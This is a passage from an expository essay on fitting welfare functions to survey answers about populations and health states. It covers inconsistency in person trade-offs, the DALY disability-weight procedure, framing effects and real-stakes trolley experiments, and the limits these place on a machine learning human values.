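Any function fitted to these answers describes Americans who take online surveys. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies to the nine experiments, found none, and recommends repeating the experiments with samples from around the world. The second reviewer would start with the questions about adding one person, to see whether people in countries with worse living conditions are less in favor of adding neutral lives. Allanson and Robson's British participants chose to create a second group in more than half of their decisions, which at least suggests that Americans are not alone in valuing additional people.

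The critical-level formula, N × (Q − α), fits judgements about happy populations surprisingly well. On average, participants were roughly indifferent between 1,000 people at +100 and 100,000 at +70, which implies a critical level of about 70. This level also explains why they welcomed 100,000 people at +90 and turned down a billion at +50. But the formula implies that adding a neutral person is a serious loss, whereas participants considered it harmless or slightly good. It also cannot explain why they favoured worlds with additional suffering people.

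A variable value view does better. It multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that grows more and more slowly:

W = Q × g(N)

If g(1,000) is 1, indifference between 1,000 people at +100 and 100,000 at +70 implies that g(100,000) is 100/70, or about 1.43. Preferring 1,000 people at +100 to a billion at +50 implies that g(1 billion) is below 2, so multiplying the population by a million less than doubles its value. The unhappy versions of these questions give almost the same numbers. The formula also predicts that adding a happy person improves a neutral world, and improves an empty world more than a full one.

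The function would need a weight on suffering to account for populations that contain both happy and unhappy people. The figure of 61.8 per cent implies a weight of about 1.6, unless Bruers's reversed question shows that the figure is an effect of wording. The weight would also have to vary from person to person, since more than a third of participants gave answers that imply a weight of about 1. The second reviewer makes the same point about all the averages, which may not describe anyone's view. The weight would explain the answers about mild happiness and extreme suffering only if the researcher first replaced the numbers on the scale with participants' own sense of how intense each level is. Cooper and colleagues note that even ordinary life-satisfaction scores have no natural unit.

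This formula becomes more dangerous to maximise as it fits the comparisons more closely. In a world of 1,000 people at −100, W is −100. Adding 1,000 people at −50 raises the average to −75 and g to about 1.06, so W rises to about −79, and a machine maximising W would create them if it had no better option. Participants rejected this when asked in general terms. Every additional unhappy life would count as a loss only if g grew at least in proportion to N, as it does on the total view, but a billion people at +50 would then be far better than 1,000 at +100.

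## How inconsistent the answers are and what can be done about it

In a study by Caviola and colleagues, about a third of the participants who compared miserable worlds preferred the one where more people suffered, then said it was bad for such people to come into existence. A utility function cannot represent both answers, because it gives each outcome a single number.

Health researchers have measured four ways in which people's answers can conflict. Someone's exchange rates may not multiply along a chain of questions. For example, they may value one A at two Bs and one B at three Cs, but not value one A at six Cs. They may also choose A over B and B over C, but then C over A. Their answers may differ between two types of question, or when they answer the same question on another day.

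### Exchange rates that don't multiply

Suppose a respondent says that treating 1 person in state A is as good as treating 10 in state B, and that treating 1 in B is as good as treating 10 in C. To be consistent, they should also say that treating 1 in A is as good as treating 100 in C. If they say 30 instead, a machine that multiplies the first two answers will give a patient in A more than three times as much weight, relative to one in C, as a machine that uses the direct answer.

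Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004), in *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses*, tested this rule on 44 master's students, who compared every pair among four chronic health states and a fatal one. None of the 39 students whose answers were suitable for analysis met even a minimum version of the rule. Their answers followed it no more closely when the states were similar in severity. Raising the reference group from 10 people to 100 also made no improvement among the 22 students who answered both versions.

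The rule also failed with members of the public. In *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, Dolan and Tsuchiya (2003) interviewed 130 people in York about groups of patients aged 5, 20, 35, 55 and 70, all about to die. Each respondent ranked the groups by who should get five more years of life, then made trade-offs between the groups they had ranked first, third and fifth. In one version of the questionnaire, 100 people in the fifth-ranked group were worth 59 in the third on average, and 100 in the third were worth 52 in the first. So 100 people in the fifth-ranked group should have been worth 0.59 × 52, or about 31, in the first, but when respondents compared those two groups directly, the average answer was 43.

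Dolan and Tsuchiya suggest that respondents care about the difference between the two numbers as well as their ratio. Choosing 31 patients over 100 means 69 fewer people get treatment, and the ratio doesn't reflect this. If this explains the mismatch, larger groups should make it worse, and they did. With groups of 1,000, the direct answer was about 1.5 times the chained one, compared with 1.3 and 0.9 times in the two versions with groups of 100.

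Fairness is another possible reason, since someone who wants to give every patient a similar chance will give similar answers to every comparison. *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility* (Baron, Wu and colleagues, 2001) reports a test of this in which 20 people, mostly students, judged how many times worse one condition was than another, with no patients to choose between. On average, they judged blindness in one eye to be 0.138 times as bad as blindness in both, and blindness in both to be 0.174 times as bad as being both blind and deaf. Multiplying these gives 0.024 for blindness in one eye relative to being both blind and deaf, but comparing those two conditions directly gave 0.106. Fairness can't explain this mismatch, because nobody was allocating treatment. Baron and colleagues suspect that people start from their judgement of one condition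 and adjust it too little for the next.

Chained calculations therefore tend to give more extreme exchange rates than direct questions. The figure of 64 people implied by Cooper and colleagues' results on life satisfaction came from multiplying three ratios of 4. A direct question might well have produced a smaller number.

### Different questions, different answers

Baron and colleagues' participants also rated blindness on a line from no impairment to being blind and deaf, placing it about three-quarters of the way along. Their person trade-offs gave it a value of 0.38, and their judgments of how many times worse one condition was than the other gave it 0.17. Nineteen of the 20 participants had just said that going deaf was worse for a blind person than going blind was for a healthy one, which puts blindness less than halfway along the line, yet 19 of the 20 then placed it halfway or further.

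People can give different answers under two methods without making a mistake. In Damschroder and colleagues' interviews, the median participant's time trade-off implied that saving 130 people with paraplegia was as good as saving 100 healthy people, but the median answer to the person trade-off was 100. Participants who think everyone has an equal claim to be rescued can defend both answers. When the comparison was between curing the spinal injury and saving lives, the medians were 176 and 135, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

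Even two very similar tasks can produce different answers. *Testing non-monotonicity in health preferences* (Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues, 2024) asked 90 economics students to consider living in each of seven health states for 0, 13, 24, 38 or 57 more years. The students ranked the five durations in one session and chose between pairs of them in two others, with a week between sessions.

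Many students wanted more years in a given health state up to a point and fewer after that. Someone might prefer 24 years of severe pain to immediate death, but also prefer 24 years to 57. These preferences are consistent, but they don't fit the usual QALY formula, which gives every year in a state the same value, so that more years are always better or always worse. For at least one state, 48 per cent of students showed this pattern in their choices and 71 per cent in their rankings.

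Most of that gap comes from 20 students whose choices formed cycles and whom the researchers classified separately. Without them, the figures are 62 and 67 per cent. But a difference remains for some health states. For one that combined moderate pain with extreme anxiety, 27.5 per cent showed the pattern in choices and 43.5 per cent in rankings. Reversals, in which a student chose one duration over another but ranked them the other way round, ranged from 1.5 per cent for the mildest state to 33 per cent for this one.

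Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues think that seeing all five durations together makes people notice how a bad state becomes harder to bear over time, while choosing between two makes them focus on the number of years. Because the sessions were a week apart, some reversals may be changes of mind, but random changes would not explain why the pattern was more common in rankings.

### Choices that go round in a circle

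A student who prefers 13 years to 24, 24 to 38 and 38 to 13 has made a cycle. No utility function can represent these choices, because the value of 13 years would have to be higher than itself. Twenty of the 90 students made at least one cycle, but the rate for each health state was between 1.1 and 9 per cent.

Occasional slips could account for all of the cycles. Each student made ten choices for each of the seven states, one for each pair of the five durations. If a student has a settled order for the durations, a slip between two neighbours in that order only swaps them, but a slip on any of the other six pairs creates a cycle. Across the seven states, that gives each student 42 chances to create one. If students slipped on 0.6 per cent of those choices, 22 per cent of them would have at least one cycle, which is the share observed.

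This doesn't prove that the cycles were slips, especially since the students had to confirm each choice in writing. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011) describe the same dispute in research on health values, where some argue that apparent cycles are only random error. They designed an experiment to distinguish random error from genuine cycles. But cycles this rare are a minor problem for a machine that already allows for error.

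### Answers that change from one day to the next

Most surveys ask each question once, so they can't show whether the respondent would give the same answer on another day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which people recruited online chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. Nineteen people in the first study and 52 in the second answered enough questions for analysis.

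Participants made their usual choice at least 99 per cent of the time on the easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three hard pairs in the second study. In one hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant, while patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three years and had no elderly dependant. These percentages overstate how consistent people were, because a person's usual choice is by definition the one they make at least half the time, so the lowest possible score is 50 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 participants always gave the same answer to each of the six pairs.

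On the hard pair above, participants took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it, so haste does not seem to be the cause of the inconsistency. They changed their answers more often when a model fitted to all their choices gave the two patients similar scores, as a random utility model predicts. This is further evidence that adaptive methods get less reliable answers when they seek out close comparisons.

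Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each of a participant's sessions and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched for about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with about 74 per cent for models of different people. The researchers find this gap surprisingly small, but the comparison makes people look less stable than they are, because the models of the same person were each fitted to a single session and so were less precise than the models of different people, which drew on all of each person's sessions. Even when the researchers simulated answers that followed a fixed rule perfectly, predictions from different sessions' models matched for only 88 to 89 per cent of pairs.

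### The two questions behind the disability weights

The best-documented attempt to repair inconsistent answers was part of the Global Burden of Disease project, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank ran in the 1990s to compare the harm done by diseases around the world. The project counted disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. Each condition has a disability weight from 0 for full health to 1 for death, the reverse of the QALY scale. *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making* (Fox-Rushby, 2002) describes how the project set the weights.

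In August 1995, health professionals from every region of the world met in Geneva and answered a pair of person trade-off questions about each of 22 conditions. Each question had two options, and the panel members named the number of people, n, that made them equally good. For blindness, the first option in both questions was to extend the lives of 1,000 healthy people by one year. The alternative was to extend the lives of n blind people by one year in the first question, and to cure n people of blindness for one year in the second.

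If blindness has a disability weight of w, a year of life with it is worth 1 − w. The first question then gives 1,000 = n × (1 − w), so w = 1 − 1,000/n. Curing blindness for a year is worth w, so the second question gives 1,000 = n × w, and w = 1,000/n. An answer of 5,000 to the second question implies a weight of 1,000/5,000 = 0.2. The consistent answer to the first is 1,250, since 1 − 1,000/1,250 is also 0.2.

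| Disability weight | Answer required on the first question | Answer required on the second question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | No number is large enough |
| 0.05 | 1,053 | 20,000 |
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| 0.6 | 2,500 | 1,667 |

Panel members received a table of matching answers like this one, and each had to choose a single weight that fitted both questions. They then discussed the highest and lowest values as a group and could revise their own in private. The median became the condition's weight. Blindness fell into a class with a weight of 0.6, so a year of life for 1,000 sighted people counts as much as a year for 2,500 blind people.

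Someone who thinks that blind people's lives are just as worth extending has to answer 1,000 to the first question. This gives blindness a weight of 0 and so implies that curing it has no value, which is the QALY trap again. Arnesen and Nord (1999), in *The value of DALY life*, objected that the procedure forces people to violate their ethical beliefs when they answer the first question. The researchers had also told participants that mismatched answers were logically inconsistent. Mansley and Elbasha (2003), in *Preferences and person trade-offs*, proved that the required relation holds only for one class of social value functions, and a rational person's values may lie outside it.

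Under Doctor and colleagues' weaker formula, the values of extending a blind person's life and of curing blindness need not add up to 1. Someone who answers 1,000 and 5,000, for example, values the first at 1 and the second at 0.2. The formula still requires exchange rates to multiply along a chain, because they are ratios of values, and A/B times B/C equals A/C whatever the values are. Answers that fail to chain are therefore harder to excuse than the mismatch that the Geneva panel had to remove.

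Essink-Bot, Stouthard and colleagues, who were coordinating a European project on disability weights, defended the procedure in a letter about Arnesen and Nord's article. They replied that the weights describe how severe conditions are and do not imply that disabled people's lives are worth less. Without weights, preventing or curing a disability would count for nothing. But they agreed that the two questions were different and need not give the same value, so their letter is a good defence of having weights but not of making the answers match.

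Arnesen and Nord quote another defence, from a 1997 article that Murray, one of the project's leaders, wrote with Acharya. The article reported that, "after appropriate deliberation", people in different groups preferred to extend healthy lives. If the deliberation included the table, this is weak evidence, because anyone who gave a condition any weight had to favour healthy people on the first question. The correlations above 0.9 between different groups' weights have a similar weakness, since groups that follow the same rule are likely to reach similar numbers.

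Group discussion can change answers more than consistency checks do. The European project valued fifteen disease stages in five countries, using a panel discussion followed by consistency checks. *Cross-national agreement on disability weights* (2003) reports that the discussion moved the person trade-off numbers for severe depression and severe asthma more than a hundred times as far as the checks did. For quadriplegia, the discussion and the checks moved the numbers equally.

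Arnesen and Nord report that Murray's team had proposed a new approach by 1999. Salomon, Vos and colleagues produced new weights for the project's 2010 round in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012), and they call these weights more rigorous and credible than the old ones. More than 30,000 people answered household and web surveys, in which most questions asked which of two imaginary people was healthier. The researchers fitted a model with normally distributed errors to these choices, then used questions about the benefits of health programmes to place the results between 0 and 1. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* kept the paired comparisons and added surveys in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden.

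Asking who is healthier avoids the ethical conflict because respondents don't have to decide whose life to extend. A machine could learn from their answers how bad people think blindness is, but not how they would choose between blind and sighted patients. Salomon and colleagues conclude that people in different cultures broadly agree about losses of health, but these people could still disagree about whom to save.

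### Handing the contradiction back

Baron and colleagues gave respondents more freedom than the Geneva panel had. In interviews with 22 people, they pointed out inconsistencies, such as when two of a person's answers implied one figure for blindness in one eye but a third answer gave another. They asked the person to make the numbers agree, and asked if the numbers could agree and still reflect the person's true opinions. Nearly everyone was willing to try, though not everyone succeeded. On a logarithmic scale where 0 means perfect consistency, average inconsistency fell from 1.06 to 0.46 for person trade-offs and from 0.29 to 0.07 for ratings on a line.

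It is less clear whether the new numbers were closer to what people valued. If people have a stable inner scale that the questions distort, correcting the distortion should bring different methods into agreement. The average gap between ratings and person trade-offs shrank from 0.187 to 0.151, but this seems to be because people lowered ratings that had been too high, not because their ratios had become consistent.

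In another experiment, 60 students answered questions about paralysis and about loss of sight and hearing, in either order. Those who received a consistency check on one method became more consistent on both methods, while a control group did not. Baron and colleagues take this as support for consistency checks. The result could mean that the students had come to express their values more accurately, or that they had learned to multiply.

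The decision analysts Keeney and Raiffa, whom Baron and colleagues quote, defend such checks by arguing that people are usually less sure of some answers than others, so they can change the vague ones and keep those they feel strongly about. This works only if respondents have good reason to accept the rule, and in Geneva they did not. A researcher should also keep the first answers alongside the revised ones, to show how far each person's judgements had to move.

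Damschroder and colleagues also showed participants how their answers to two types of question compared and asked them to reflect on the comparison. This method loses the least information, because a participant can explain that the gap comes from a belief in equal treatment. But it takes an interviewer's time, and it may still leave the machine with two numbers when it needs a single one. Stuart Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author, has proposed keeping contradictory preferences and weighing them against each other when building the utility function.

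### Averaging, excluding and asking again

The simplest remedy is to treat every contradiction as random error and find the function that best fits all the answers. If a respondent says that 1 patient in A equals 10 in B, 1 in B equals 10 in C, and 1 in A equals 30 in C, least squares on a logarithmic scale changes the first two exchange rates to 6.7 and the third to 45. The fitted rates are consistent with each other, but all three differ from the respondent's answers.

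This compromise makes sense if errors are equally likely in either direction, which may be roughly true of day-to-day changes in answers. It is not true of chaining failures, because direct answers usually fall short of what the chain implies. Adding respondents will not cancel an error that most of them share, so the result will depend on how many direct questions the researcher happened to include.

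Treating changes over time as noise also discards their order. The model gives the same result for someone who picks patient A in five sessions and patient B in the next five as for someone who alternates, although the first person may have permanently changed their mind. Boerstler and colleagues also raise the possibility that some people who switch are indifferent. Their strategy would then be stable even though their answers are not, but the choice would still matter to both patients.

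Another option is to drop respondents who contradict themselves. Dolan and Tsuchiya used a test weaker than the chain rule. It required only that the first- and fifth-ranked groups be further apart in value than either was from the third. Between 10 and 41 per cent of respondents failed it, depending on the version of the questionnaire. Among the rest, the average direct and chained answers were statistically indistinguishable. But in three of the four versions, about three-quarters of these remaining respondents still gave a direct answer above the chained one, so most individuals were still inconsistent.

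Excluding respondents also changes whose values count. Forty per cent of respondents aged 65 or over failed the weaker test, compared with 17 per cent of those aged 16 to 34. In a study of how to rank patients by age, excluding those who failed removes many of the people with the most at stake.

*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) recommends dealing with answers that change over time by sampling each person's judgements repeatedly, so that the result is more likely to reflect deeply held views than passing ones. This is hard on respondents, and only 29 of the 82 people whom Boerstler and colleagues recruited for their second study answered every question. People patient enough to make 600 kidney decisions may not be typical. Repetition also cannot detect a constant bias, since someone who adjusts too little between conditions every day will look stable.

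## How wording and the lack of real stakes change answers

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or presentation when the outcomes are the same. Researchers detect it by giving equivalent versions of a question to different groups and comparing the answers. Repeating a question in the same words tests only whether answers are stable, not how much the wording influences them. A separate concern is that respondents have nothing at stake, because their answers don't affect any real population.

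### Lives saved or lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine an unusual disease from Asia that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent chose the first. The other group chose between the same programmes, described by how many people would die. They read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second gave a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first.

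*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated this experiment, known as the Asian disease problem, with 36 samples of participants and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

Suppose a machine assigns a utility of 1 to saving all 600 people and 0 to saving nobody, so the gamble is worth 1/3. It would learn from the first group that saving 200 people is worth more than 1/3, so each additional survivor counts for less than the one before, and it would learn the opposite from the second group. If it pooled the answers, about 47 per cent would favour the certain programme, and it would infer that people are almost indifferent, although neither group was.

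The usual explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" makes them compare outcomes with 600 deaths, while "die" makes them compare outcomes with no deaths. A welfare function has no reference point, so fitting one to the answers will wrongly attribute the shift to a difference in how much people value the outcomes.

The same could happen with the worlds of 2 million people at welfare 10 and 5 million at welfare 5. Imagine a respondent who holds the total view but, like many people, weighs losses more heavily than gains, in this case twice as heavily. If the question describes the smaller world as the present one, moving to the larger adds 3 million lives at welfare 5, a gain of 15 million. It also lowers the welfare of each of the 2 million existing people by 5, a loss of 10 million that the respondent counts as 20 million, so the respondent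 refuses to move. If the question starts from the larger world, the respondent also refuses to move. The first answer implies a critical level above 5/3 and the second a critical level below it, although the respondent's critical level is zero.

### Proportions and large numbers

People often prefer a programme that saves 225 of 300 people at risk to one that saves 230 of 900, although the second saves five more lives. This preference is called proportion dominance because the share of people saved influences the choice more than the number saved.

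In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. If a machine fitted Allanson and Robson's formula to these medians, counting each survivor as 1 and each death as 0 and assuming no critical level or aversion to inequality, it would estimate β at about 0.19, which is close to the average view, where β is 0.

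But the machine would be wrong to infer this preference for averages. In the first example, all 1,200 people exist whichever programme goes ahead, so saving 230 of them gives both a higher total and a higher average than saving 225. The average view seems to fit the answers only if the machine treats each group at risk as a whole population. Klein and colleagues' project did not test proportion dominance, so there is less evidence about the size and reliability of this effect than there is for the Asian disease problem.

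Scope insensitivity is a failure to value a larger amount of something much more than a smaller amount. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

Few households could spend $8,000 on birds, so a hundredfold rise in payments was unlikely. The questionnaires also described the three numbers as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of the bird population, so people who thought in proportions had little reason to distinguish between them. Reviews of later surveys found that payments usually rise with the size of the good, but often much less than proportionally.

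A welfare function fitted to answers that are insensitive to scale flattens too early. In the bird survey, a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised payments by 10 per cent, and at that rate a millionfold increase would raise them by a third. The variable value formula fitted to Caviola and colleagues' results was almost as flat, and assigned less than twice the value to a population a million times larger. Some of their participants may think that additional people matter less in a huge population, but people who cannot picture the difference between a million and a billion would produce the same curve, whatever they valued.

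### Rewording the person trade-off

Person trade-offs can also be asked in reverse. In *An Assessment of Inconsistencies in the Valuation of Hypothetical EuroQol Health States*, Wittrup-Jensen, Lauridsen and Pedersen (2008) give the example of asking either how many chronically ill patients would have to be cured to match saving 10 people from death, or how many deaths would be acceptable in return for curing 10 chronically ill patients. Someone who answers 50 to the first question should answer 2 to the second.

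Pinto (1995), in *Is the person trade-off a valid method for allocating health care resources?*, gave 30 economics students equivalent versions of person trade-offs and found that their answers changed with the wording. The values inferred from those answers still predicted how the students would divide resources between patients.

*An Empirical Assessment of the Person Trade-Off* (Wittrup-Jensen and Pedersen, 2008), a larger study, found that some changes of wording matter much more than others. Interviewers visited 580 Danish adults at home, and each adult answered one of four versions of the trade-off. Two versions were about treating people already ill, and two were about preventing illness in healthy people. Within each pair, one version fixed the number of people saved from death at 10 and varied the number spared a condition. The other fixed the number spared the condition at 1,000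 and varied the number saved from death.

Wittrup-Jensen and Pedersen expected the second version to change the values by making people think of deaths as losses, but it made little difference. At a 10 per cent significance threshold, the two versions gave different values for 5 of 16 health states in the prevention pair and 2 of 16 in the treatment pair, while chance alone would produce one or two in each pair. This was a mild test, though, because both versions offered respondents two programmes that helped people and neither asked them to accept a death.

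Changing prevention to treatment had a larger effect, with significant differences for 6 of the 16 states in one comparison and 11 in the other. In the versions that fixed the number of lives at 10, the average values imply that preventing 100 deaths is as good as preventing about 250 cases of the worst health state. When the programmes treated people instead, the figure was about 375 cases. The paper's results section suggests that people put more emphasis on prevention, while its discussion says that they prefer treatment. The design cannot show which is right, because no respondent chose between preventing an illness and treating one.

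The answer options distorted the values further. In the versions that started from 10 lives, respondents could say that sparing 10 people a health state was as good as saving 10 from death, which gives the state a value of 0. The next option was 50 people, which gives a value of 0.8. The average for the worst state in the prevention version was 0.60, which no respondent could have given, so a machine that used it as the typical view would match nobody's answer. To produce that average, between a quarter and two-fifths of respondents must have judged the state to be as bad as death, while everyone else gave it at least 0.8.

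### Two options or four

Most questions about populations offer only two worlds. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people have more options. They wrote 307 moral dilemmas, about half adapted from film plots and the rest about decisions an AI system might face. One group of participants saw two options for each dilemma. Another group also saw a compromise, which kept part of what each side wanted, and a "reframed" option, which approached the conflict in a new way.

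An added option was the most popular choice in about 61 per cent of dilemmas, and one of these, the compromise, was the most popular in 36 per cent. Random choice would already give 50 and 25 per cent, because two of the four options were new. Only 31 people took part across the two groups, with five judging each dilemma, and the researchers had designed the new options to reduce the conflict. The result shows that many people will reject both original options if they have an alternative, but not how their preference between those two would change.

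Choi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Guzmán and colleagues (2022), in which 1,745 people judged dilemmas about war and could choose intermediate options. In at least one version, 71 per cent chose a compromise. A questionnaire that offered only the two extremes would have recorded these people as favouring one or the other.

Adding an option to a population question also changes what the machine can learn. Suppose the respondent can choose a third world of 3.5 million people at welfare 7.5. Its total is 26.25 million, higher than that of either original world, so someone who holds the total view will choose it. So will someone with a critical level of 3, because by that measure it scores 15.75 million against 14 million and 10 million. The new question therefore doesn't separate these two views as the original pair did, though someone who holds the average view will still choose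 the smallest world. Researchers need both kinds of question, the pair to better distinguish these formulas and the longer list to check whether the pair forced people into a choice they would rather have avoided.

### What people say they would pay

Economists have compared hypothetical and real payments many times, often by asking one group what they would pay for something and charging another group for it. The difference between the two is called hypothetical bias. List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 studies and found that people overstated their payments by a factor of about 3 on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of hypothetical to real payments of 1.35 in 28 studies, with a few very large ratios pulling up the mean.

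If everyone overstated everything by the same factor, the ranking of the options would stay the same and a machine could ignore the bias. The bias matters when it differs between the options. List and Gallet found that the bias was smaller for private goods than for public ones, so a comparison between them would be wrong. No one knows whether people exaggerate their concern for large populations more than their concern for high welfare.

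### Trolley problems with real shocks

Moral choices are harder to test than payments. In the trolley problem, a runaway train is usually heading towards five people and can be diverted onto a track with one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a real version with mice. Each of 192 students faced two cages connected to an electroshock machine. Five mice in one cage would supposedly receive a painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button within 20 seconds to send the shock to a single mouse in the other cage. No mouse was shocked.

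Of the students who faced the real choice, 16 per cent left the shock on the five mice, compared with 34 per cent of the 83 students who imagined the same situation. Under a logistic random utility model, the hypothetical answers imply that redirecting the shock is better by 0.66σ, and the real choices imply that it is better by 1.66σ. If the errors were the same size in both settings, a machine that learned from the hypothetical answers would underestimate how strongly the students facing the real choice favoured the smaller harm.

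One or two weeks before the real decision, the students had also judged ten hypothetical dilemmas. Those judgements did not predict who would press the button, but students who had been more willing to sacrifice one person for several felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision. The study was large enough to detect a fairly small relationship between the judgements and pressing the button. *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019) reports that it had at least a 97 per cent chance of detecting one as strong as that found among the students who imagined the mice.

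However, the students rated how appropriate an action was in the ten dilemmas, which were mostly about killing people, whereas in the real decision they had to choose what to do, and the harm was to mice. No student faced the mouse dilemma in both imaginary and real form, so the study cannot show whether people mispredict their own behaviour in the same situation. The students were also, on average, 55 per cent sure that no shock would be given.

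Bostyn and colleagues had ruled out human victims because victims would have to consent, which would change the dilemma. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes a later experiment that used human volunteers anyway, with real shocks. Participants answered hypothetical dilemmas and came to the laboratory two weeks later, where two volunteers were about to receive a painful but safe shock. Participants could do nothing, or walk up to a third volunteer, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder to shock them instead.

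*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that, among 794 people in two studies, hypothetical answers moderately predicted real choices. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Neither the volunteers' gender nor how close participants stood to them made a significant difference.

Each participant then faced the same choice again, after watching the first shock. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more fairly. A welfare function based only on how many people are shocked in the second round would have to treat these switches as random error. Other participants said that the pair at least had each other, or that they didn't want to be responsible for who suffered. A formula can therefore leave out what people are responding to in real choices as well as in hypothetical ones.

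*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) tested trolley choices with real money, replacing the people on the tracks with other participants' $1 bonuses. The 301 participants had all answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier. They now made decisions in 15 scenarios, knowing that one might be carried out and that their own bonus would be safe if they were the one deciding. Those who had always minimised deaths in the earlier study were more likely to minimise lost bonuses. In the six scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, between 83 and 90 per cent of participants, depending on their personality scores, always destroyed the smaller number.

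Surprisingly, answers about imaginary deaths somewhat predicted choices about real dollars years later. But few people have strong feelings about a stranger's $1 bonus, and when most participants choose alike, there is little disagreement to predict. Together, the experiments suggest that hypothetical answers tell us something about what people do, but too little to predict an individual's choice with confidence.

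### Why nobody can test population questions this way

These experiments were possible because the researchers could replace death with a shock or a lost dollar and keep the conflict between harming one person and harming several. The stakes of a population question can't be lowered in the same way, because the choice is about whether people come to exist at all.

A researcher could let participants choose between inviting two people to a study and paying them $10 each, and inviting five people and paying them $5 each. The choice would be real and the numbers would match the two worlds. But the people who were not invited would still exist, so the experiment would measure views about sharing money, not about creating lives. Real births can't serve as a check either, because parents have children for many other reasons. A government's decision to change the size of its population would not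 reveal what any one citizen preferred.

The best available checks are therefore indirect. Researchers can test whether respondents' answers about populations predict their other answers, or their real choices about existing people. A successful prediction is some evidence that respondents took the questions seriously, but it cannot show that they would create the world they chose.

### No preference, or a distorted one

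Framing effects may occur because people have no preference and make up their answers, as some critics of surveys argue. Or people may have a preference that the question distorts. Their answers can then still carry information about that preference, just as a thermometer that reads 3 degrees too high can still respond to changes in temperature.

If people have no underlying preference, their answers to one wording should do little to predict their answers to another, and they should still have no settled view after seeing both. If they do have a preference, a change of wording should move most people's answers in the same direction and largely preserve how people rank relative to one another, so that those who care most about population size under one wording also do under the other. People should also be able to say which version misled them, and their answers should predict choices that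 don't share the wording.

Most experiments cannot separate the two explanations because each person sees only one version. Wittrup-Jensen and Pedersen's study shows how far the averages moved but not whether individuals kept their order. Pinto found that the answers predicted allocation choices, and Dickinson found that they predicted choices years later. Both findings favour a real but distorted preference, although one study was tiny and the other concerned money.

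Some framing effects may also arise because respondents interpret the wording differently. A respondent might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two versions of the Asian disease problem do not describe the same outcomes. Experiments that added the word "exactly" have had mixed results, with the effect remaining in some.

Both explanations can be right about different parts of the same answer. Almost everyone prefers saving 600 people to saving 200 however the question is worded, but their willingness to gamble changes when the options describe how many people will "die" instead of how many will be "saved". Similarly, people may firmly believe that adding happy lives is good and still have no settled exchange rate between the number of lives and their quality. In that case, a machine should assign high confidence to the belief and treat the exchange rate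 as a range, at least as wide as the gap between the answers that different wordings produce.

A survey has to use several wordings to measure that gap. This doesn't remove the distortion, and averaging the answers can create a view that nobody holds, as pooling the two versions of the Asian disease problem does. Showing the same person both versions reduces the framing effect in that problem without eliminating it, and lets the researcher ask which answer the person wants to keep. But comparing whole populations side by side can also affect answers, and may have encouraged Caviola and colleagues' participants to judge miserable worlds by their averages.

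Time to reflect also changes answers. Among Caviola and colleagues' participants, it strengthened the preference for larger totals. But reflection only counts as a remedy for wording effects if it also brings answers to different wordings closer together.

Fuller descriptions also change answers. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes experiments by Kusev and colleagues in which people who read the full consequences of each action in a trolley problem were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. But the odds that they would do so were still about five times higher if they could flick a switch than if they had to push someone onto the tracks. Complete information removes misunderstandings about what will happen, but people can still care about how it happens.

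## Why no ranking of populations fits every intuition

Even if a respondent never misread a question, ignored differences in wording and gave the same answers every day, a machine could still fail to find a welfare function that fits those answers. This is because some judgements about populations look reasonable individually but cannot all hold in one ranking.

### The mere addition argument as a survey

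The philosopher Derek Parfit, who named the repugnant conclusion in 1984, also found an argument that reaches it through steps many people accept. A researcher could present the argument to a respondent as a series of questions.

Suppose one million people live at welfare level 100, and we add another million at level 10 whose lives are worth living and who don't affect the first million. Parfit called this kind of change mere addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives the usual view that adding worthwhile lives cannot make an outcome worse.

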